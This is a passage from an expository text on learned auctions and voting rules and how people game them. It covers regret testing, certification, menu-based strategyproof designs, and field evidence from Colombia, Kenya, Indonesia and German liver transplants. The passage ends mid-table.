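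For two bidders and two items, with values uniform from 0 to 1, Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, computed a proven upper bound of 0.892 on the revenue of any strategyproof auction. RegretFormer's 0.902 exceeds this bound, so we know that part of it must come from regret, even without searching for profitable lies. The same is true of a version of RegretNet they tested, which earned 0.908. Revenue below the bound, however, doesn't show that an auction is strategyproof. With the tighter budget, RegretFormer earned 0.862 and still had regret of 0.018. The seller would have done better on both counts with GemNet, a learned auction that is strategyproof by design and earned 0.876.

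For a single bidder, there is a formula for how much revenue a seller can keep. Rahme and colleagues use a result, which earlier authors credit to Noam Nisan, that an auction with average revenue $P$ and average regret $R$ can be turned into one with zero regret and revenue of at least

$$\big(\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{R}\big)^2$$

The seller lists every combination of items (or chances of items) and price that the auction could produce, cuts all the prices by a share $\eta$, and lets the bidder choose. The bidder takes the option they like best, so they gain nothing by lying. Suppose a truthful bid used to lead to a price $p$ and regret $r$, and the bidder now chooses an option whose old price was $p'$. At the old prices, that option was better than the truthful one by at most $r$. The discount saves the bidder $\eta p'$ on the chosen option and would have saved $\eta p$ on the truthful one, so $\eta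 p' + r \ge \eta p$, and $p'$ is at least $p - r/\eta$. If $P$ and $R$ are the averages of $p$ and $r$, average revenue is at least $(1-\eta)(P - R/\eta)$. This bound is highest at $\eta = \sqrt{R/P}$, which gives the formula $(\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{R})^2$.

Because the formula uses square roots, a small regret lowers the guaranteed revenue by much more than its own size. An auction with revenue 1.01 and regret 0.02 guarantees 0.75, while one with revenue 1.00 and regret 0.01 guarantees 0.81. With one bidder and two items, the reported revenue was 0.575 for RegretFormer and 0.553 for RegretNet. Using the regrets that You and colleagues found, the formula guarantees 0.514 for RegretFormer and 0.531 for RegretNet, which reverses their order. It is not known whether the formula holds for strategyproof auctions with several bidders, but a version holds under the weaker requirement that telling the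 truth is each bidder's best choice on average when the others are truthful.

### A protocol for testing a learned auction

These results suggest an order of work for someone who has to judge a trained auction network.

1. Compare the claimed revenue with a proven ceiling, if one exists.
2. Run the item-by-item grid. If a gradient search later finds less than the grid's lower bound, the gradient search has failed.
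3. Run gradient ascent from the grid's best bids, from noisy copies of the truthful bid and from random bids, at several learning rates. Record the best bid seen at any step, not just the last.
4. Double the number of steps, then the number of starts, and continue until the estimate stops rising.
5. Try a search that doesn't use gradients, and false bids that worked against other networks.

The transferred bids in step 5 failed to expose RegretFormer, but they did expose another network. When Ivanov and colleagues trained single networks on a mixture of auction sizes, EquivariantNet had the highest revenue, but transferred bids showed that its regret was up to four times that of RegretFormer. If each bidder submits only one number, a grid over bids can do most of the searching. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) uses such a grid and finds relative regret below 4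 per cent at every true value tested. That study estimates each bidder's average allocation from only five trials, so the highest estimate on the grid may be high by chance. The tester should evaluate that bid again on new trials. Even a search that passes every check gives only a lower bound on regret, which is why *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) computes proven upper bounds instead.

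The values used for testing matter as much as the search. Dütting and colleagues proved that, with enough training profiles, average regret on new profiles is close to average regret on the training sample, provided both come from the same distribution. Real bidders may all want the same item, or their values may rise over time. Rahme and colleagues tested rising values with one bidder and two items, raising the highest possible value steadily from 1 to 2. ALGnet kept training on the new values and adapted, while a RegretNet trained only on the old ones did not. A tester should therefore measure regret again on values that are correlated across bidders, clustered near the extremes, or drawn from any available past bids that are plausibly honest.

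A low average regret can also hide large gains. Under the mixed rule in the one-item example, with both values uniform from 0 to 1, a bidder's average regret is 0.017, but the regret reaches 0.1 when the bidder's value is 1 and the rival bids 0. An average regret of 0.001 allows 1 per cent of profiles to have a regret of 0.1, and a bidder who can guess the other bids will lie only in those. The tester should report the highest regret found and the share of profiles above some tolerable amount. Random sampling is a poor way to find the worst cases, since 10,000 draws will miss a one-in-10,000 profile more than a third of the time. Letting the gradient search change the true values and the rivals' bids along with the false bid is better, because it then looks for the profile where lying gains the bidder most.

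## Training, certifying or constructing a rule so that lying pays less

A designer who finds ways to gain by lying to a learned rule can try to remove them before anyone uses it. The designer can train the rule against people who lie, prove a limit on how much any lie could gain, or give the rule a structure that prevents anyone from gaining by lying, however training turns out. The table draws on An and Du's comparison for auctions.

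| | Training against lies | Certifying a trained rule | Constructing a truthful rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules it can produce | Almost any | Those simple enough to check | Those with the required structure |
| Guarantee | None beyond the lies tried | A proven limit on the gain in the cases checked | No lie pays, if the assumptions about preferences hold |
| Main computing cost | Searching for lies throughout training | Solving a hard optimisation problem for each case | Small for one bidder, large for several |
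| Typical failure | The search misses profitable lies | The proof takes too long, or misses the case that matters | The structure excludes better rules |

### Training a voting rule against strategic voters

Li and colleagues trained two networks together, a voting network that picks the winner and another that casts false ballots. The voting network works on the graph of voters and candidates described earlier, whose lines carry the voters' scores. In each of four rounds, it updates the numbers stored on every line, using the two points at its ends, and the numbers stored at every point, using a pooled summary of the lines that meet there. After the last round, each candidate has a single number, and a softmax turns these numbers into chances of winning.

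This network can be applied to elections with any number of voters and candidates. Li and colleagues trained it to imitate known rules in elections with up to 50 voters and 10 candidates, then tested it with 100 voters and 20 candidates. It matched Borda's rule almost perfectly and plurality in 92 per cent of elections, but instant runoff in only 49 per cent.

For the work on strategic voting, they trained the network to maximise welfare. If $p_j$ is candidate $j$'s chance of winning and $W_j$ is the social welfare if $j$ wins, the loss is

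$$L_{\text{welfare}} = -\sum_j p_j W_j$$

The strategy network takes voters' utilities and outputs the scores that strategic voters submit. Its loss for voter $i$, with utilities $u_{ij}$, counts only that voter's interests:

$$L_i = -\sum_j p_j u_{ij}$$

In the softmax version of the Borda example, the false ballot a, c, d, b raises the third voter's expected utility from 0.705 to 0.867. If the other two voters value b at 1, a at 0.5 and the rest at 0, total expected utility falls from 2.43 to 2.09. Training the strategy network makes such ballots more common, and training the voting network then adjusts the rule to recover some of the lost welfare.

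Two restrictions limit the strategy network to what one voter could do. The voting network's weights stay fixed while the strategy network learns, and the gradient of voter $i$'s loss passes only through voter $i$'s own ballot. The scores must also stay within a fixed range or add up to a fixed total, so nobody gains influence by writing larger numbers.

On average, 20 per cent of the voters in each election were strategic, and the rest reported their true utilities. Li and colleagues gave the strategic voters three levels of information. In the private setting they knew only their own utilities, and in the public setting they knew everybody's. In the results setting they also knew what the outcome would be if everyone voted honestly.

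### Testing the trained rule with new liars

At every level of information, Li and colleagues compared three procedures:

1. Train a voting network on honest ballots, freeze it, and train a strategy network against it. This shows how much harm lying does to an ordinary rule.
2. Start from the same ordinary rule and train both networks together.
3. Freeze the voting network that came out of joint training, and train a new strategy network against it.

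The third procedure is the most informative because it freezes the rule and gives new liars time to study it. During joint training the rule keeps changing, so welfare might stay high only because the strategy network cannot adapt fast enough.

Strategic voting lowered welfare whether it was measured as the sum, product or minimum of utilities, and the liars gained even when they knew only their own utilities. In the private setting, joint training helped in every case, and new strategic voters did no better than the ones the rule had trained with. In the public setting, the frozen rule performed well in six of nine combinations of data set and welfare measure, but did worse than an ordinary rule without joint training in the other three.

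In the results setting, welfare stayed high during joint training, but the frozen rule did not reliably withstand new liars. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of resisting well-informed voters and to the theorems that rule out a fully strategyproof rule. Seeing the honest result helps a voter choose how to lie. In the Borda example, the third voter needs to know that b is the rival to push down, and can learn this from the honest result.

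Another explanation makes the public results look weaker. A voter who knows the rule and everyone's utilities could in principle calculate the honest result, so giving the strategy network that result only saves it a calculation. If that was enough to defeat the trained rule, its robustness in the public setting probably came partly from a strategy network that could not do the calculation itself. Weak attacks made defences for image classifiers look strong in much the same way.

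Li and colleagues also measured welfare rather than regret. A rule can keep welfare high while individual voters can still gain by lying, and a rule that ignored the ballots would have zero regret but poor welfare. To find out how much a voter can gain by lying, a designer would need to run the searches described earlier on many profiles, rather than rely on one network to produce good lies for all of them.

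In the private and public settings, joint training can also settle on a rule that is stable but not the best available, because each update of the voting network treats the current false ballots as fixed. This is the same limit described earlier for opponents with aims of their own.

Each run of the method took between 3 and 30 minutes on a single graphics card, but Li and colleagues lacked the computing power to fully explore other shares of strategic voters. A designer who expects half the electorate to vote tactically would have to train and test the rule again. Li and colleagues also assume that voters neither collude nor remember earlier elections.

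An optional extra penalty applies whenever giving a candidate a higher score would lower that candidate's chance of winning. Instant runoff has this flaw, and Li and colleagues trained a network to imitate instant runoff while largely removing the flaw, without losing accuracy. Removing it stops voters from helping a favourite by marking it down, but does not prevent the lie in the Borda example, where the voter marks down a rival.

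### Proving a limit on the gain from a lie

In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Michael Curry and colleagues went beyond searching for a good false bid and proved that no better one exists. They used networks whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit follows one of two straight lines, and a yes-or-no variable can record which one. Once every variable is set, the whole network is a linear formula, and a computer can find the best bid exactly.

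A mixed-integer programming solver can find the bidder's best bid without trying every combination of settings, which would take far too long. It fixes a few variables at a time and calculates an upper limit on the bidder's utility for all combinations with those values. If this limit is below the utility of a bid it has already found, it discards those combinations. When no combinations are left to check, the best bid found is optimal. Subtracting the utility of a truthful bid from the utility of this bid gives the bidder's exact regret at that profile, apart from tiny rounding errors.

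RegretNet, the auction network from the previous section, must be modified before this method can be used on it. Its softmax is curved, so Curry and colleagues replaced it with sparsemax, which also produces shares that add up to 1 but is made of straight pieces. RegretNet also calculates payments by multiplying two unknowns, the payment fraction and the reported value of what the bidder gets, which makes the problem much harder for the solver. They therefore had some networks set payments directly and penalised overcharging in training. With one bidder and two items, this reduced the average time per profile from 7.2 seconds to 0.03. About 5 per cent of profiles then involved an overcharge, but the average overcharge was less than 0.0002.

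Certified regret was higher than the regret that 1,000 steps of gradient search found. For one network with two bidders and two items, the search found an average regret of 0.006 for the first bidder, and the certificates gave 0.011. Across all the networks, the search found between 53 and 84 per cent of the certified amount, though on different random profiles. The next table shows certified results for networks that set payments directly.

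| Bidders | Items | Average certified regret | Seconds per profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.011 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.021 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.034 | 161 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.024 | 72 |

Adding an item increases the computation more than adding a bidder does, because a false bid contains one number per item, while the other bidders' bids stay fixed. The largest auction Curry and colleagues tried had three bidders and three items. Their networks had more regret and less revenue than the original RegretNet, and the team could not tell whether the design or the training settings caused the difference.

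A certificate of this kind covers every lie one bidder could tell at one profile of true values, but it doesn't cover other profiles. Most certified regrets were small, but a few profiles had regrets of about 0.1, ten times the average. If none of 1,000 random profiles had a regret above a given limit, a designer could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of all profiles exceed it. A bidder who knew which profiles those were could still wait for one to occur and then lie.

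Checking a fine grid of profiles is not a practical alternative. Two bidders with two items have four values in total, so a grid with steps of 0.01 has 100 million points. At 5.5 seconds per point, certifying one bidder's regret would take about 17 years on one such computer. The designer would still need to bound how much regret can change between grid points.

### Proofs that cover every bid

In an auction for a single item, the designer can check a simpler property called monotonicity, which means that raising a winning bid never makes the bidder lose. If the rule is monotone and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, no bidder can gain by lying. Monotonicity concerns only who wins, so the designer can train a network to choose the winner and calculate the payment afterwards.

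*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) uses a solver to prove that an auction rule is strategyproof at every possible profile. The bidders' values are correlated, so a high value for one makes a high value for another more or less likely. With three or more such bidders, even approximating the best auction is NP-hard. The solver treats all the bids as unknowns and searches for a bidder who wins with one bid and loses with a higher one. If it proves that no such case exists, the rule is strategyproof at every profile.

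This was possible because the networks were tiny, with two layers of 20 units. Guo and colleagues trained them to give the item to the bidder who adds most to expected revenue. That target is usually not monotone, but its violations are small and scattered, and networks this small cannot reproduce them. With two bidders and ordinary distributions, the first network they trained passed the check. With three to five bidders, at least six in ten attempts passed.

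When a network fails, the solver returns bids that expose the failure, and the designer can train on them. If training doesn't fix the problem, a repair step during the auction always does. Suppose a bidder wins with any bid from 0.4 to 0.6, loses between 0.6 and 0.7, and wins again above 0.7. At a price of 0.4, a bidder who values the item at 0.65 gains 0.25 by bidding 0.5. The repair raises the price to the highest losing bid, 0.7. The bidder then gains nothing by lying, but the item may go unsold when the bidder's value is 0.5.

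Revenue was close to the upper limit for any strategyproof auction. With two bidders, the average shortfall was 0.26 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for a version of RegretNet that passed the same check and 4.2 per cent for a second-price auction with the best minimum price. With five bidders, it was 0.87 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent for RegretNet and 2.4 per cent for the second-price auction. Guo and colleagues also trained 100 networks on each of two distributions designed to be difficult. The best networks that passed without repair earned 0.435 and 0.452, while the best repaired networks earned 0.444 and 0.463.

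The method does not scale easily. Verifying the five-bidder RegretNet version, which had 50 units per layer instead of 20, took between 21 and 100 minutes. The proof also relies on a simple property, monotonicity in each bid, which is not enough to make an auction of several different items strategyproof.

### Letting a bidder choose from a menu

An auction can also remove the reason to lie by offering each bidder a menu of outcomes and prices that the bidder's own bid cannot change. The auction uses the bid only to pick an option from the menu for that bidder. A truthful bid gets the bidder the best option on the menu, so lying cannot get them a better one.

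The second-price auction works this way. If the rival bids 0.5, the bidder's menu is "the item for 0.5" or "nothing for 0". Under the mixed rule from the previous section, the price on the menu includes a tenth of the bidder's own bid, so the bidder can lower the price by bidding less than the item is worth to them.

Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that every strategyproof auction can be described by menus. With the other bids fixed, a bidder's menu lists every combination of outcome and price that the bidder could bring about. Bidding truthfully must give the bidder the best item on the menu, because otherwise the bidder could gain by lying.

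With only one bidder, the designer just has to find the most profitable menu. RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced alongside RegretNet, does this with a single layer of units. Each unit stands for one option $k$, with a list $x_k$ of the chances of getting each item and a price $p_k$. For a bid $b$, the unit calculates

$$b \cdot x_k - p_k$$

which is what the option is worth to a truthful bidder. The network picks the highest, and always includes the option of getting nothing and paying nothing. Training moves the chances and prices to raise average revenue. There is no search for lies and no penalty on regret, because the auction is strategyproof at every step of training.

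For two items whose values are independent and uniform from 0 to 1, the best menu offers either item for 0.67 and both for about 0.86. A buyer who values them at 0.7 and 0.3 buys both, because the pair gives a gain of 0.14 and the first item alone only 0.03. Average revenue is about 0.55, compared with 0.50 from selling the items separately. Dütting and colleagues report that RochetNet recovers the best menu in cases like this in under ten minutes. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) explains that a menu with enough options can approximate any strategyproof auction for one bidder. Some distributions need very long menus, and *Mode Connectivity in Auction Design* (2023) allows for infinite ones.

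### When several menus promise too much

With several bidders, the menus can allocate the same item twice. Suppose one item is for sale and each of two bidders can buy it for 0.5. If both value it at 0.8, both will choose to buy it. With values uniform from 0 to 1, both bidders choose to buy a quarter of the time, so the menus' apparent average revenue of 0.5 is impossible.

Giving each bidder half the item when both choose it would bring back the reason to lie, because bidder 1 would get the whole item whenever bidder 2 chose something else. In a learned auction, bidder 2's menu depends on bidder 1's bid, so bidder 1 could bid high to make the item expensive for bidder 2.

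Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024), in *GemNet*, solved this problem by changing prices after training. A network produces each bidder's menu from the other bidders' bids alone. During training, a penalty applies whenever the bidders' choices add up to more than one of any item. This leaves a small share of profiles with conflicts, which the repair then removes:

1. Lay a grid over the bidders' possible values.
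2. For one bidder and one grid point of the others' values, work out what the others would choose for each bid this bidder could make. This shows which of the bidder's options would cause a conflict.
3. Find the smallest price changes that make the bidder prefer some conflict-free option in every case, by at least a safety margin.
4. Repeat for the other grid points, then for the other bidders, taking account of the prices already changed.

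A solution always exists, because high enough prices make a bidder choose nothing. In the one-item example, the repair could leave bidder 2's menu unchanged. Bidder 1's price can stay at 0.5 when bidder 2 bids less than 0.5, but otherwise it has to exceed 1 so that bidder 1 never buys. The repaired auction earns 0.375, while the best possible is 0.417. Because a repair can remove every conflict and still leave a mediocre auction, it helps to start from menus that rarely conflict.

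The safety margin extends the result from the grid to every bid. Wang and colleagues limit how fast the network's menus can change as its inputs change, so the value of each option can move only slightly within half a grid step of any point. An option that is ahead by the full margin therefore stays ahead. Bidders cannot exploit the repair because the price changes in each bidder's menu depend only on what the other bidders bid.

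The published margin appears too small for bidders who add up the values of three or more items. It allows one grid step for changes in the bidder's own values, but if each of three values moves by half a step, their total moves by one and a half steps. A larger margin would fix this and would probably reduce revenue only slightly.

The repair is practical only with shortcuts. For two bidders and two items, a direct approach requires solving 10,000 optimisation problems averaging 9,771 seconds each, or about three years in total. Wang and colleagues skip grid points without conflicts, hold most choices fixed, ignore options nobody would pay for, and use a coarser grid where the menus change slowly. That leaves 3,527 problems of about one second each, or roughly an hour in total.

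The next table gives average revenue when bidders' values are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The first three auctions are strategyproof. AMenuNet learns an affine maximiser, a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction with adjustable weights on bidders and bonuses for particular allocations. It is strategyproof whatever the weights, but it cannot represent every strategyproof auction. The last column gives the higher revenue of RegretNet and RegretFormer, neither of which is strategyproof.

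| Bidders, items | Each item sold separately | AMenuNet | GemNet | Best regret-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 2, 5 | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.310 | 2.437 |
| 3, 3 | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for GemNet in the first and last rows, 0.898 and 1.655. Even if the table's 0.878 is correct for two bidders and two items, GemNet earns only about 3 per cent less than the regret-trained network, so a seller gives up little revenue for a complete guarantee.

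A case with a known optimum gives better evidence. Andrew Yao worked out the best auction for two items when each value can be only one of two numbers, and in one version that auction earns 12.740. GemNet's menus earned 12.708 before the price changes and 12.740 after them, while AMenuNet earned 10.285. RegretNet's 12.805 is above the optimum, so it depends on bidders telling the truth even when lying would benefit them more.

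The grid is the main obstacle to larger auctions because it grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items. It becomes impractical when a bundle can be worth more or less than the sum of its items, because ten items form 1,023 possible bundles and a bidder may value each one differently. *BundleFlow* (2025) shows how to learn menus of bundles for one bidder, and identifies the computation needed for GemNet's repair as the remaining barrier to using them with several bidders.

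### Why voting has fewer truthful designs

A voter's menu is also the set of candidates the voter could make win, given everyone else's ballots. A voting rule is strategyproof if each voter always gets their favorite candidate on their menu.

Two bidders in an auction can take different things from their menus, but an election gives everybody the same winner, so one candidate has to be the best on every voter's menu. The designer cannot use prices to steer voters away from a conflict, or let one voter leave with nothing while the others carry on, and so can only shorten the menus. With three or more possible winners and no limits on preferences, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that a rule that doesn't use chance has to shorten them until one voter can choose any possible winner and the others have no choice.

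Other designs are possible when voters' preferences are limited. The best known is the median rule from the library example. It needs single-peaked preferences, where each voter has a favourite point on a line and likes other points less the further they are from it in either direction.

Suppose five voters have favourites of 10, 30, 40, 70 and 90, and the rule picks the median, 40. Given the other four reports, the voter at 70 can get any result from 30 to 40 but no other. That range is the voter's menu, and honest voting already gives the best point on it. If the rule took the average instead, the result would be 48, and the same voter could raise it to 54 by reporting 100. The median also has the lowest total distance from the voters' favourites, so if that is the measure of welfare, choosing this strategyproof rule sacrifices no welfare.

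Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median stays strategyproof when designers adjust it by adding fixed artificial favourites. Adding two at 0 lowers the example's result from 40 to 30. Any strategyproof rule that uses only the voters' favourite points and treats voters alike must take this form. *A Survey of Online Auction Mechanism Design Using Deep Learning Approaches* (2021) describes MoulinNet, a network by Noah Golowich and colleagues that learns rules for placing facilities, based on Moulin's work. As with RochetNet, designers can train it for any goal they choose, because every rule it can represent is strategyproof.

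Approval voting is another exception if voters see each candidate as either acceptable or unacceptable. They can then never do better than approving exactly the acceptable candidates. If they prefer some acceptable candidates to others, they may gain by not approving all of them.

Truthful rules are also easier to find when people care only about what they themselves receive. If pupils take turns in a random order to choose from the remaining school places, no pupil's report can change their own menu of places, so lying can't help them. *MenuNet* (2026) uses learned menus for matching markets with flexible quotas and is also strategyproof by construction.

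Under Boston's old system for assigning school places, some parents got better schools by misreporting their preferences, while others reported honestly and lost out. Curry and colleagues note that the city replaced that system with a strategyproof one for reasons of fairness.

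## Measuring and handling responses once a rule is in use

Boston could adopt a strategyproof rule because it needed only families' preferences. A benefits office or a lender must judge need or risk from details that people can change, so it has to watch how they respond once its rule is in use. The data will also change for reasons unrelated to gaming. Fybish and Susnjak separate outside causes, such as an ageing population, from changes that a model brings about, such as when a hospital's triage system alters which patients arrive. If claimants look poorer this year than last, some may have lied, but a recession could also explain the change.

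A rule's distribution map includes only the changes that the rule causes. Researchers have four main ways to isolate these changes, and each estimates only part of the map.

| Method | What it estimates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count reports on either side of a threshold | Movement across the threshold under the current rule | People who move well past it |
| Compare with data the rule doesn't use | The gap between reports made with and without a reason to game | Differences in who is in the two data sets |
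| Release the rule to some people or places first | The average difference between the data under two rules | Rules nobody has tried, and slow responses |
| Audit true circumstances | The share of reports that are false | Real changes that people make only to qualify |

### A jump in Colombia's poverty scores

In the 1990s, Colombia began scoring families from 0 (poorest) to 100, using interviews about their housing, utilities, education, income and household members. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) studies the records of about 18 million people whom municipalities interviewed between 1994 and 2003. Sometime after July 1997, municipal officials received the formula for the score.

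Before 1998, the number of people did not clearly jump at the threshold score of 47. From 1998, far more people scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over time. A gap like this gives a rough measure of gaming. If about 1,000 people would normally score within three points on each side of the threshold, and the records contain 1,300 below and 700 above, roughly 300 have moved from above to below.

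Camacho and Conover also calculated scores from household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no reason to look poor. Those scores were smooth at 47, so a change in the economy can't explain the jump. The jump also didn't come from interviewers getting better at finding poor families, because the split between richer and poorer neighbourhoods stayed about the same.

Counting people near the threshold would have missed one of the most blatant cases. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31. They came from different neighbourhoods, but their recorded answers on schooling, earnings and possessions were identical. By looking for repeated answers within each municipality and month, Camacho and Conover flagged about 415,000 people. Of these, 97 per cent scored below the threshold, compared with half of the people in the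 1993 survey. That total depends on how much repetition counts as suspicious, so it isn't an estimate of all the cheating.

The 45,000 records also shared a supervisor, a coordinator and a data-entry clerk, which suggests that officials made up the answers. Camacho and Conover argue that local politicians wanted votes, and the jump at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close. A threat model that covered only claimants would have left out these officials and politicians. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite an estimate that the manipulation was worth 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

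Gaming also undermines a common method of evaluating a benefit by comparing people just below the threshold with people just above it. Camacho and Conover warn that this comparison is invalid once officials or claimants can choose which side someone is on.

### Releasing a rule at random

*The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna and colleagues, 2018) describes a randomised release in Indonesia that found little distortion. In randomly chosen provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile phone SIM cards to the census it used to decide who gets aid. In a later survey, households in those provinces under-reported televisions by 16 per cent, a figure that Björkegren and colleagues quote. But the effect faded and television sales didn't change, so households apparently hid their televisions from interviewers for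 a while but kept buying them. Because the provinces were chosen at random, the difference could be attributed to the census question, and the sales figures helped distinguish false reports from real changes in behaviour. However, a television was only one item among many, so hiding one probably did little to improve a family's chances of getting aid.

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) randomised payments by person and week, then tested a rule built from the responses. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use. Kenyan lenders use similar apps to set credit limits. In some weeks everyone got a flat payment, so the app recorded their normal behaviour. In others, the app offered money for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The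 number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to money as the number of people they called during working hours.

The team used these responses to estimate what it costs people to change each behaviour. They assumed the cost grows with the square of the change, so a person who gains $\beta$ cents per action adds $\beta/c$ actions, where $c$ is the cost parameter. The estimates were 0.03 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A reward of one cent per action should therefore lead to about 33 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. A designer can use these estimates to predict how people will respond to untried linear rules. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a designer who can simulate the distribution map can retrain as often as necessary without involving real people.

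In the last stage, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted that they had, for example, a high income. Some faced a standard rule fitted to normal behaviour, while others faced a robust rule fitted to how the team expected people to behave once they tried to game it. For income, the standard rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, while the robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents and kept most of the reward for outgoing calls. The app showed the rule to only some participants. The table gives the typical error in dollars (the root mean squared error) across all the characteristics the app predicted.

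| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour, no rewards | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rewards, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rewards, rule shown (predicted) | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Rewards, rule shown (actual) | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When the rule was shown, the robust rule's error was 11 per cent lower than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.021$). For income alone, the difference could easily be due to chance. The cost model predicted the robust rule's error well but greatly overstated the damage to the standard rule, so it is more useful for ranking rules than for forecasting how badly one will fail. Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income, so most of the error in the table does not come from gaming.

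Few designers can afford an experiment like this. The team also asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each reward. Their guesses correlated with the measured costs at only 0.30. In simulations, rules based on the guesses still did substantially better than the standard rule for one of two characteristics and about as well for the other.

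### Audits and the liver score

Since 2002, the United States has ranked patients waiting for a liver by a score called MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), with weights fitted statistically to patients' survival. The original version used three blood tests and, unlike the previous system, gave no extra priority for a stay in intensive care. Jason Snyder, in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010), found that these patients' use of intensive care fell sharply after the change, especially where several transplant centres competed. The drop is evidence that centres had been using intensive care to raise their patients' priority.

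Blood tests are harder to fake than the need for a bed in intensive care, but MELD had a weak point. One of the tests measures creatinine, which builds up when the kidneys fail. Dialysis removes it, so the original formula gave patients on dialysis the maximum value of 4. Compared with a normal value of 1, this adds

$$9.57 \times \ln 4 = 13.3$$

points on a scale from 6 to 40. In 2012, investigators in Germany, which also used MELD, found that staff at the university hospital in Göttingen had reported dialysis that patients had not received. A national commission then checked records from all 24 German liver transplant programmes and found serious, systematic violations at four. A count around a threshold would not have helped, because the score needed to get a liver depends on who else is waiting. The number of organ donors in Germany fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013, which many people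 blamed on lost trust. If so, honest patients paid for the fraud twice.

An office that wants to know how common false reports are should choose some of its audits at random. If it checks 400 random approved claims and finds 40 false ones, the rate is 10 per cent, give or take 3 points. Checking only suspicious claims catches more fraud per audit but can't give this estimate. Inspectors also need to be hard to predict. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of fish vendors in Chile by Andres Gonzalez-Lira and Ahmed Mobarak. In that study, stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish led vendors to learn how the inspections worked and evade them better.

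### How polls change ballots

Voters learn about one another mainly from polls. In Surugue and Destercke's model of plurality voting, a voter can treat the published result as the most plausible and similar results as possible. Suppose a poll of 30 voters gives 14 votes to a, 3 to b and 13 to c, and ties go to a. One of b's supporters likes a second best and thinks up to two voters may change their minds. Candidate b can't win, but c might beat a by one vote, so switching to a can only help. If the poll instead gives 10 votes to a, 9 to b and 11 to c, b still has a chance, so a cautious supporter stays with b.

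Real voters respond less predictably. In *One in a Million* (2020), Alan Gerber, Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues reported two field experiments on turnout. Before the 2010 elections for US state governors, they showed some people a poll suggesting a close race and others a poll suggesting a clear lead. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was but did not affect whether they voted. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect.

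Information can affect voters more when it leaves less doubt about the winner. Until a reform, voters in some French overseas territories voted after exit polls from the mainland had revealed the winner. In 2015, Rebecca Morton and colleagues estimated in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* that this knowledge lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. Those who did vote were also more likely to choose the expected winner. An ordinary poll leaves more doubt, which may explain why the American experiments found little effect.

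Strategic voting limits what a designer can learn from old ballots. Suppose that 42 voters like a best, 43 like c best, and 15 like b best and a second. After a poll, all of b's supporters vote for a, so the record shows 57 votes for a, 43 for c and none for b. A new rule trained on such ballots will treat b as a candidate nobody wants, and data from more elections of the same kind won't correct the error. Voters would also respond to the new rule, so even a rule that fits the old ballots perfectly may not fit the new ones.

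A designer can try to infer people's true preferences from their votes, using a model of how they vote under the old rule, but a ballot for *a* looks the same whether it comes from a supporter of *a* or of *b*. It is better to collect some rankings that can't affect any result, for example in a confidential survey. These would serve the same purpose as the weeks without rewards in Kenya. People have no reason to lie in such a survey, although they may not think as hard about their answers.

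### Retraining or commitment

A designer who finds gaming can keep the rule, retrain it on the gamed data, commit to a rule that puts less weight on what people can fake, hide the rule, or check more reports. Keeping the rule is sometimes reasonable. Björkegren and colleagues point out that if everyone is equally able to fake, all the reports shift by the same amount and predict just as well as before, although people still waste effort. Prediction suffers when people differ in that ability. In Kenya, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

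In the next example, retraining can settle on a worse rule than commitment would produce. Half of all claimants need €100 and half need €300. In each group, half can't exaggerate their need. The other half can, but exaggerating by $d$ euros costs them $d^2/400$ euros in effort and risk. The office pays a fixed sum plus $\beta$ times the reported need, so claimants who can exaggerate gain most by adding $200\beta$ euros to their true need.

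If the office fits its rule to honest reports, it sets $\beta = 1$ and pays what people report. Those who can exaggerate then claim €200 too much. When the office retrains on the resulting reports, the best fit is

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1+\beta^2}$$

so the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settles at 0.68. An office that takes the response into account would instead choose the $\beta$ with the lowest error after people have responded. With the fixed sum adjusted to suit, the mean squared error, in units of €100 squared, is

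$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

which is lowest at $\beta = 0.59$.

| Rule | Weight $\beta$ | Exaggeration | Typical error | Paid to an honest person who needs €300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
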